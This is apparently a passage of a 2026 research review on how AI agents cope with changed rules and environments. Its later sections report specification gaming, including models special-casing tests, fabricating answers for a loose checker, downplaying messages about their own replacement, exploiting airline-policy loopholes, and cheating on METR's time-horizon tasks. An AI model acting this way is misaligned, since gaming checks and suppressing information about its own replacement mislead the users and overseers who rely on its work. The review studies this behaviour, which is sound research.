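| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group of tools early. If that group worked, the model usually stayed with it, but if not, it often kept calling tools that failed. In the continued sessions, its accuracy after two periods was 0.82 if group B kept working, but only 0.41 if the working group switched back to A and 0.38 if it switched to C.

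Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 kept favouring the group that had worked first. After turn 40, it sent 82 per cent of its calls to group A when A was working, 40 per cent to group B when B was working, and 17 per cent to group C when C was working. Ye swapped the tools' roles and confirmed that this pattern came from the order in which the tools had worked, not from their names. The pattern looks like a habit, but it formed within a single session while the model's weights were fixed, as did the trading agents' habit of buying the wrong shares.

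Ye counts a return to the old, now failing group as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group before the change. An agent that never settled may still be exploring.

### When calling every tool makes sense

GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest accuracy scores but still completed most turns. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and any supporting tools the task needed, without taking a forbidden action. After turn 40, GPT-5.5 completed 98 to 100 per cent of turns when group A or B was working, and 87 per cent when group C was. It often called several groups on the same turn, so one of them usually worked.

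An agent that calls each of the three groups once per turn completes every task without having to notice that anything has changed. But only a third of its calls go to the working group, so its accuracy score is 0.33 after one change, 0.11 after two and 0.04 after three.

GPT-5.5 also scored low in the sessions without another change, which confirms that its low score was not mainly a failure to adapt. After two periods, its accuracy was 0.28 when group B kept working and 0.27 when group A returned. It was lower, at 0.14, only when the unfamiliar group C took over.

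Calling several tools can be sensible when any of them may fail and an extra call does little harm. Ye notes that extra calls can slow an agent down or exceed a service's limits, so the best strategy depends on how the agent is used. In this test, each group either worked or failed consistently until the next change, so GPT-5.5 could have dropped the failing groups after a few turns with little risk. Its hedging was also incomplete, and it completed only 69 per cent of turns when group A returned and group C later took over.

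A second experiment suggests that GPT-5.5 chose its tools partly according to their apparent purpose. Ye gave agents five groups of storage management tools and changed the tools' descriptions, instructions and results to vary how the groups seemed to relate to one another. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when each supposedly returned a different part of the information, but only 1.15 on average when they were presented as rival providers of the same report. Calling all five was the right choice in the first version, so the low accuracy score there doesn't indicate a fault. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also called fewer groups when they were presented as rivals, but it settled on one that did not work.

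GPT-5.5 could focus on the working group when told how, since the prompt raised its accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86. Everitt and colleagues measured a similar gap between what an agent can do and what it does, using towers of blocks. The same advice made little difference for MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so not knowing the strategy isn't their only problem. Ye suggests that these models may need further training, and observes that the two models that responded to the prompt are also the more capable ones, though this pattern comes from only four models.

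An agent could score high on this test without explicitly pursuing a goal. It could simply follow the rule given in the prompt, which was to repeat whatever worked last and switch after a failure. Following that rule requires no prediction, so the test is better at exposing rigid habits than at identifying planners. The test also doesn't show what deliberation contributes, because Ye ran every model at medium reasoning effort where that setting was available.

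### Replaced factors and reversed effects

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), simple switching is not enough, because the agent has to learn how several pieces of information combine. The benchmark puts agents in charge of decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each case, the agent reads a set of figures and chooses one of four actions, from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can invent test cases, called probes, to see how well each action would do, and it decides how many to try.

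Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. Suppose a bank's rule is to take stronger action on large payments and on new accounts. After the change, payment size no longer matters but the number of recent password resets does, and old accounts now get stronger action than new ones. The agent can discover the change by repeating earlier probes or by noticing that its scores have dropped.

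Wang and colleagues tested eight models, and the table shows the five best. Accuracy is scaled so that random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. Recognition of the change, also out of 100, combines the share of real changes that an agent reported with the share of its reported changes that were real.

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes per task | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
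| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |

The six models that had learned something useful before the rules changed lost an average of 27 points of accuracy in the first batch of cases afterward. Some drop is inevitable, like the first perseverative error in card sorting. But none fully recovered, and in the last two batches their accuracy was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

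The rule change accounts for only part of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose by 6 points on average. Even with the change, letting the agents keep a record of past cases and results raised accuracy by 9 points. Making agents run more probes did not help, so the problem was probably which cases they tried, not how many. For Qwen3.8-27B, the record lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model trusting results from before the change without checking them, which is the danger Run and Ding describe.

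The agents also described the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36 per cent of the episodes where they could be compared, and in 66 per cent of those for GPT-6 Luna. Agents that repeated their earlier probes were more likely to identify what had changed.

Every model recognised replaced factors more reliably than reversed effects. In 17.7 per cent of episodes, the agent identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents find it easier to revise their beliefs about which factors matter than about what a familiar factor does. But a reversal is also harder to detect, because the agent has to know the direction of the effect both before and after the change. Counting only the episodes in which the agent had the original direction right would show how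 much of the gap comes from holding on to old beliefs.

An agent that misses a reversal may still be pursuing its goal explicitly. If the bank's agent still believes that new accounts are riskier, it will keep acting against them because it predicts a good result. An agent with a fixed habit would behave the same way. Telling the agent that old accounts are now riskier would distinguish the two, because an agent that acts on its predictions should then change its next decision.

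## How agents revise a plan when their working environment changes

In the bank example, the agent's whole task was to work out a hidden rule. An agent doing ordinary work on a computer relies on unstated conditions, such as which folders it can write to and what a command does by default. When one of these conditions fails, the agent must find another way to do the same job. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. In its tests, the user's request and the check for success stay the same, but a condition that a successful approach depended on no longer holds.

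### Breaking an assumption

A random change to the environment might make the task impossible, or have no effect because the agent never uses what changed. Singh and colleagues avoid both problems with AGNI, an automated pipeline that starts from successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times in a terminal, where it controls a computer by typing commands. If at least one attempt passes, GPT-5.5 reads all eight and lists the assumptions behind them.

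Suppose a successful run saved its output in a folder called /workspace. The run worked only because the folder allowed writing, which the instructions never promised. AGNI can break this assumption by making the folder read-only. The agent can still complete the task, for instance by restoring write access first, but the original commands now fail. (The scoring ignores whether someone might have had a good reason to make the folder read-only.)

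GPT-5.5 then builds the changed environment and writes a solution for it. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once in eight new attempts, and every successful attempt must show that it dealt with the change. The agents being tested get the original instructions, which don't mention the change.

Each of the seven models tested ran into the changed part of the environment in more than 90 per cent of its attempts, and successes that avoided it were rare. This suggests that the changes affected more than just GPT-5.5, although that model supplied the assumptions. A bigger limitation is that AGNI keeps only changes that break a working solution, so the results show how agents cope with disruptive changes but not how often such changes happen in practice.

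### How much success the agents lose

The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the changed ones. The main test set has 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, a collection of terminal tasks. Average success fell from 84.1 per cent on the originals to 53.4 per cent on the changed versions, a gap of 30.7 points. Success also fell on two other task sets, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent.

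The table gives the results on the main set. The share kept is success on the changed tasks divided by success on the originals.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | About medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
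| GPT-OSS-120B | About medium | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | Off | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Not applicable | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Success on the original tasks does not reliably predict how well a model adapts when the tasks change. GPT-5.4-mini came second on the original tasks, but Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both beat it by more than 12 points on the changed tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than xAI's Grok-4.20 on the original tasks but lower on the changed ones.

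DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran with reasoning switched off, kept the largest share of its success, so an agent can adapt well without a long chain of thought before each command. But the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what reasoning would have added.

### Telling the agent what changed

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but gave no advice on how to deal with it. The recovery fraction is the part of the adaptation gap that this information closes:

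$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

Each $P$ is a success rate. If an agent solves 80 per cent of the original tasks and 50 per cent of the changed ones, rising to 71 per cent when it is told about the change, it has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points it lost, or 0.7 of the gap. The seven models recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent.

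Revising a plan after the working environment changes resembles the experiment in which people learned that two paths had swapped destinations. The outcome is worth as much as before, but the old actions no longer lead to it. An agent that ran a fixed sequence of commands would gain nothing from being told about the change, so agents that do benefit must choose partly based on information about what their commands will do. This is weaker evidence that they explicitly predict outcomes, because reading that a folder is read-only could trigger a familiar fix without the agent working out any consequences.

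The recovered share also overstates what better detection alone would achieve, because an agent that reads about the change at the start can plan around it, while one that discovers it halfway through has to abandon a plan it has already begun.

### From noticing to changing course

An agent might fail because it never notices the change, or because it notices and carries on anyway. To find out which, Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label every step of the runs on the changed tasks. An agent has recognised the change when it treats a result as unexpected. It has diagnosed the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a fix. It has revised its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle.

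| Share of runs reaching each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised the change about equally often. Grok-4.20 fell short mostly between noticing that something was wrong and finding out why. In 40.7 per cent of runs, it repeated an approach it had already seen fail, or a trivial variation on it, which is perseveration in the strict sense. GPT-5.5 did this in 9.8 per cent of runs. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

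Finding the cause seems to matter even when an agent gets past the obstacle. Grok-4.20 completed 64 per cent of the tasks where it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, but only 20 per cent of those where it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96 and 68 per cent. Some of this difference may arise because easier changes are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 has other weaknesses. A revision counts only if it works, so the last row of the table combines agents that never tried another method with agents that tried one and failed. GPT-5.5 also ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. But the lack of reasoning can't fully explain Grok-4.20's result, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and adapted well.

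The same model sometimes adapts in one run and persists with its original plan in another. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, which is usually done with the nohup command. AGNI had disabled nohup. In one run, the model read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server working.

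Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent had to count the lines containing words such as ERROR in some log files. AGNI had stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned counts of zero. GPT-5.5 identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words weren't there. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw contents of the files, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

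Kimi-2.6 had to restore an updated biography to a website. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had automatically reused an old decision to keep the previous biography and marked the conflict as resolved. Two runs of Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised the old text. One run checked it against the request and put the update back. The other accepted Git's "resolved" status and declared the job finished. That status usually does mean success, but the run had already read text showing that the update was missing.

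### More reasoning effort

Singh and colleagues varied reasoning effort in three models while keeping the weights and tasks the same.

| Model | Effort | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 85.4% | 41.5% | 44.0 | 49% |
| | Medium | 91.4% | 53.8% | 37.6 | 59% |
| | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 75.0% | 22.2% | 52.8 | 30% |
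| | Medium | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| | High | 84.2% | 35.3% | 48.9 | 42% |
| Kimi-2.6 | None | 83.0% | 65.5% | 17.6 | 79% |
| | Low | 90.1% | 72.7% | 17.4 | 81% |
| | Medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| | High | 91.8% | 70.8% | 21.0 | 77% |

Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks by 20.4 percentage points, to 61.9 per cent. Higher effort also improved its performance on the original tasks, which would have raised its success on the changed ones somewhat even if it had adapted no better. At low effort, the model kept 49 per cent of its success when the tasks changed. If it had kept the same share at high effort, it would have solved about 46 per cent of the changed tasks, so about 16 of the 20.4 points come from better adaptation.

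GPT-OSS-120B also adapted better with more effort, as the share of success it kept rose from 30 to 42 per cent. The gap reflects little of this improvement because it narrowed by only 4 points.

Kimi-2.6 gained from a little reasoning but scored 3.9 points lower at high effort than at medium. Singh and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models can overthink. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may also have cut off some of its longest reasoning, and with 140 tasks the drop could be chance. Kimi-2.6 already kept 79 per cent of its success with no reasoning effort, so reasoning had less left to improve.

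### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

To isolate the effect of training, Singh and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 terminal tasks. They trained some copies only on original tasks, using either GRPO or ECHO. GRPO, the method used for R1-Zero, rewards the model for completing a task. ECHO also trains it to predict what the terminal will print. They trained other copies with GRPO on equal numbers of original and changed tasks.

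| Training | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, changed versions of other tasks included | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the model's success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent when the environment stayed the same, and from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent when it changed. The model therefore kept close to 20 per cent of its success after a change, both before and after training. The adaptation gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but this does not by itself show that training made the model more rigid.

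A simple model explains how the gap can grow while adaptation stays the same. Suppose an agent solves a changed task only if it could have solved the original and also gets past the change. If it solves a share $b$ of the original tasks and gets past the change in a share $a$ of those, then

$$P_{\text{changed}} = ab, \qquad \text{gap} = b - ab = b(1-a)$$

With $a$ fixed at 0.2, raising $b$ from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent widens the gap from 29.0 to 45.5 points, which is almost exactly the change observed. GRPO therefore made the model better at terminal tasks but left its ability to cope with changes about the same. The result does not support the view that reinforcement learning makes agents more rigid or that it makes them plan more flexibly.

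ECHO nearly doubled the share of its original success rate that the agent kept on changed tasks, to 38 per cent. Learning to predict the terminal's output could plausibly help, because an agent that expects a particular result can notice when it gets a different one. But greater general ability could have the same effect. After ordinary GRPO, without being trained to predict output, the larger Qwen3-14B solved 65.3 per cent of original tasks and 24.6 per cent of changed ones, also keeping 38 per cent. To decide between these explanations, experimenters would have to check whether the ECHO-trained model uses its predictions when it chooses a command.

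### Training on changed environments

Including changed tasks in training more than doubled Qwen3-8B's success on new changed tasks, from 11.1 per cent to between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent, with little effect on the original tasks. Results were similar whether or not training included both versions of each task. Qwen3-14B also improved, from 24.6 to 35.5 per cent.

Rewarding success in changed environments may have taught the model to find out why a command failed, or it may have taught the model to check common causes by habit, such as file permissions and configuration settings. AGNI generated the changes in both training and testing, so checking the same causes would help in both. On TB-Lite, a separate set of tasks, success on changed versions rose only from 2.7 per cent to 4.1 or 5.0 per cent. A stricter test would exclude one kind of change from training, such as all changes to what a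 command does, and then test the model on that kind.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train the process of adaptation directly. They instructed the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to a model already trained on both versions of each task raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent without changing its weights. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9 per cent.

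Extra rewards for particular steps produced the rewarded behaviour but little or no benefit. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. The model then used such a label within two commands of a failure 88.2 per cent of the time, up from 31.5 per cent, but its commands failed more often and its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent. Another scheme rewarded a final check. The model then ran a check after its last change in 87.3 per cent of attempts, up from 49.4 per cent, but success barely changed and the model declared itself finished in only 0.3 per cent of attempts.

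The model learned to label commands as diagnosis, which is much easier than working out what went wrong. This labeling is a trained disposition that looks like planning. An agent that often writes about diagnosing and verifying may therefore have learned to use those words without getting better at adapting.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A changed work environment still resembles the old one, so an agent can fall back on what it knows about computers. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes such prior knowledge less useful by testing agents on 20 new text-based games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, set in an office, players win promotion by taking a co-worker's lunch, not by working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times with fixed weights and can learn only from the record of their earlier attempts.

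Agents sometimes learned the rules but failed to plan with them. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos about who can stay where. Claude Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but gave each guest the first suitable room without accounting for later guests, one of whom was left with no safe room. In its next attempt, it reserved rooms for guests with fewer options. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't estimate how often it happens.

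In other games, agents stopped exploring too soon. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. After a failed attempt, Opus 5 concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when the best possible score was 791. This could be explicit goal pursuit with a false belief, where the agent repeated the plan because it wrongly predicted that nothing else would score higher.

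In the game Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. GPT-5 Mini seems to play it by habit. In three of the five attempts in one run, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had rejected some of the dishes it chose this way. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness didn't matter to him.

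Half the games in Li and colleagues' study change the characters or layout between attempts but keep the underlying rule, so an agent that remembers only what worked will struggle. Claude Sonnet 5's scores improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same situation repeated but by 2.2 in these games, while Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to a new one, whereas Sonnet 5 tested the new boss's preferences from scratch.

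Li and colleagues conclude that the best human players still outscore the agents. The top human scores in each game averaged 84.3, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for strong or perfect play. The best agents were Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents, with 81.8, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, with 80.1. But the human figure uses the best of 21 to 30 players for each game, while the agents' figures average three independent runs. The average human participant scored 43.6, which was lower than the scores of ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode.

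The top three human players of each game also repeated themselves less than the agents and more often set a new personal best right after a setback. But some of the agents kept no memory between attempts, so they had little reason to try anything new.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Scores have risen very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, another test of unfamiliar environments, from the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark puts an agent in a simple visual game without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the goal and the rules. It has more to discover than in AGNI, where the user states the goal, but less to unlearn, because it doesn't start with a method that used to work.

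When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5 per cent by early June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers.

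In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, each at every level of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

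| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, low reasoning effort scored worse than none, but scores rose substantially as effort increased from low. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered, partly because scores were already close to the maximum. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller record of Astra's moves and their results. An agent that has lost this record has to rediscover the rules, and more reasoning can only partly make up for the loss.

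The harness matters for other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent is misleading because the scores come from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but accepts this if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

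The way Astra played is better evidence of explicit prediction than its score. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, which leaves little room for trial and error. In its notes, it recorded the state of the game in a compact notation of its own and wrote out sequences of moves in advance. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it met them. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. An agent that checks its predictions this way can discover that its model of the rules is wrong before its plan fails completely.

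None of this shows whether Astra would do as well on AGNI's changed tasks as its scores suggest, since Singh and colleagues tested no GPT-6 models. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action. In such a game, a single surprising result proves that the agent's model of the rules is wrong. On a working computer, a command can also fail because the network was briefly down, so retrying it is sometimes right.

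## When agents find unforeseen ways to reach a goal

In the tests with changed working environments, agents needed a new method because the usual one had stopped working. In other cases the usual method still works but a better one exists, or a rule blocks the obvious method and the agent finds a way around it. If an agent uses a method nobody planned for, that looks like strong evidence that it is working towards an outcome.

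Suppose a user asks a travel agent program for the cheapest flight to Berlin, and the program finds that a return ticket costs less than a single. It buys the return, and the user never takes the flight back. This would be good evidence of an explicit goal if three conditions hold. First, the trick was not in the training data, so the program can't be repeating it. Second, the program buys the return because it saves money, so it buys a single whenever that is cheaper. Third, it stops using the trick once it no longer helps the user, for instance because the airline has started charging passengers who skip the flight back.

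Outsiders can change the prices or the airline's rules to check whether the trick serves the goal, and whether the agent stops using it when it doesn't. It is much harder to find out whether training contained the trick, because developers seldom publish their training tasks and the web is full of advice about cheap tickets. Only the combination of steps has to be new, since any plan combines familiar steps.

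### Tricks learned in training

An exploit on its own is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. Suppose a coding agent skips difficult tests in some of its training attempts, and a faulty grader counts the skipped tests as passed. Training then reinforces the skipping. Later, the agent skips difficult tests in a project that nobody is scoring. A developer who sees this for the first time may think the agent has worked out a way to raise its score, when it is repeating a narrow trick it learned in training, without reasoning about a score.

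*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites a real case of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes special-cases programming problems, writing code that returns the expected answers for particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributes this at least partly to training that rewarded special-casing.

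A matched comparison can rule out the simplest habits as explanations for a model's behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study specification gaming, which they define as taking an action that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly. In one of their tests, a model acts as an email assistant and tells the user which messages to read or ignore. One message, from a colleague, recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. In the comparison, a similar message recommends replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model says to ignore 30 per cent of the messages about its own replacement and 10 per cent of the messages about Slack, its gaming rate is the difference, 20 per cent. A model with a general habit of dismissing product recommendations would dismiss both kinds equally often and score zero.

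Another test uses the same design with a customer service model that has to share a link to a rating form at the end of each conversation. The researchers check whether it leaves out the link more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones. If it does, it could be trying to keep its ratings high, or it could just tend to cut unpleasant conversations short. Even a matched comparison therefore needs a follow-up, such as telling the model that nobody reads the ratings.

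### A way around the airline's policy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one of the best-documented cases. In τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, the model played an airline's customer service agent, serving simulated customers under a written policy. The policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, and the grader counted refusal as the correct response to any such request. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let passengers change cabin and allowed flight changes in the higher cabins. It therefore upgraded the customer, changed the flight, and could then move the customer back to basic economy. In other conversations, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification.

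The sequence of steps suggests that the model was pursuing an explicit goal. The upgrade itself was of no use to the customer, and the model chose it because it predicted that the upgrade would make the flight changeable. The written reasoning is consistent with this interpretation. In one example, the model wrote "this could be a solution", listed the upgrade and then the flight change, and concluded that the plan was within policy. The model also reached the same outcome by two different routes, which a single fixed routine would not do.

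The model's remarks about the customers point to a disposition to help. When one customer had to rebook after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking", and Anthropic says empathy for people in difficulty appeared to drive the behaviour. A trained tendency to help distressed people could explain why the model adopted the customer's wish as an explicit goal, and planning could explain how it achieved that goal. If distress triggers the search for loopholes, the model should more often refuse a cheerful customer with a trivial reason for changing flights.

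Using the loophole lowered the model's score, because the grader counted it as a failure. This is some evidence against reward-seeking, although the model may have guessed wrongly what the grader wanted. The result does not help decide whether the model had a goal of helping the customer or a disposition to help, since either would lead to the same failure. The size of the loss is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent on the original airline tasks and 87.8 per cent on a corrected version, but the corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, by 14.9 points.

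When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent every route to a flight change, the model stopped using the loopholes. We would expect a model trying to help within the rules to stop, since it could no longer predict that its plan was allowed, but a model that tends to obey clear instructions would stop too. The rewording changed what was permitted but not what the outcome was worth to the customer. A test of whether the model's goal is to help the customer would keep the loophole open and have the customer mention that the upgrade costs more than they can afford.

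Anthropic reports that the behaviour appeared without explicit instruction and persisted across several checkpoints. This shows that it was stable, but not that it was new. Travellers are often advised to cancel and rebook, so the model could easily have learned this from text. The temporary upgrade is more likely to be a new combination. Overall, the case fits an explanation that credits both a trained disposition, which gave the model its aim, and explicit planning, which the model used to find the means.

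### Reasoning training and exploits

Bondarenko and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models would game their instructions in a chess environment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues considered that work limited to a single toy setting, and built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Every leading model they tested gamed most of these settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

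To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models in which developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model's rate of gaming was higher, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 per cent. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others, which makes sense because the training mixes included programming problems.

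In three of the pairs, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the first model was not a reasoning model, so the second differed both in its weights and in how long it reasoned. The fourth pair separates these differences better, because its first model, a version of OLMo 3, had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitation. This pair showed the smallest increase, 32 per cent, and its second model had also learned from preferred responses. Part of the increase in the other pairs may reflect greater ability, because some of the first models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The researchers also can't say how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it taught.

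They varied deliberation separately, by changing reasoning effort in six models. They point out that more reasoning could reduce gaming, by giving a model that exploits by instinct but broadly behaves well when it reasons a chance to reconsider, or increase it, by giving a model that exploits on purpose a chance to find the exploit. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort. In a test where a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, more effort made the Claude models more honest and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less honest. Some exploits therefore seem to be quick responses that reasoning overrides, while others seem to depend on reasoning.

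In a data-entry test, models mostly chose not to fabricate answers when they had an approved alternative. They had to complete several written tasks, one of which came as an empty file, and the prompt said that a program would check the answers only loosely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the fabrication rate fell below 3 per cent in every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 per cent.

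### An estimate that depends on cheating

In June 2026, the research nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

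| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which implies that the model cheated on every attempt at them. Nobody knows whether it could have solved those tasks without cheating, so counting the attempts as failures may underrate its ability. Counting them as successes would credit it with work it did not do.

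The model took different unintended routes in different tasks, which is better explained by an aim of scoring well than by one memorised trick. METR also observed a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation itself, which resembles metagaming. But a general trained habit of looking for shortcuts could also explain this behaviour. METR also says that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats. To tell whether a goal or a habit is behind the cheating, testers would have to make cheating useless, for example by telling the model that a person will discard any score gained by cheating, and see whether it stops.

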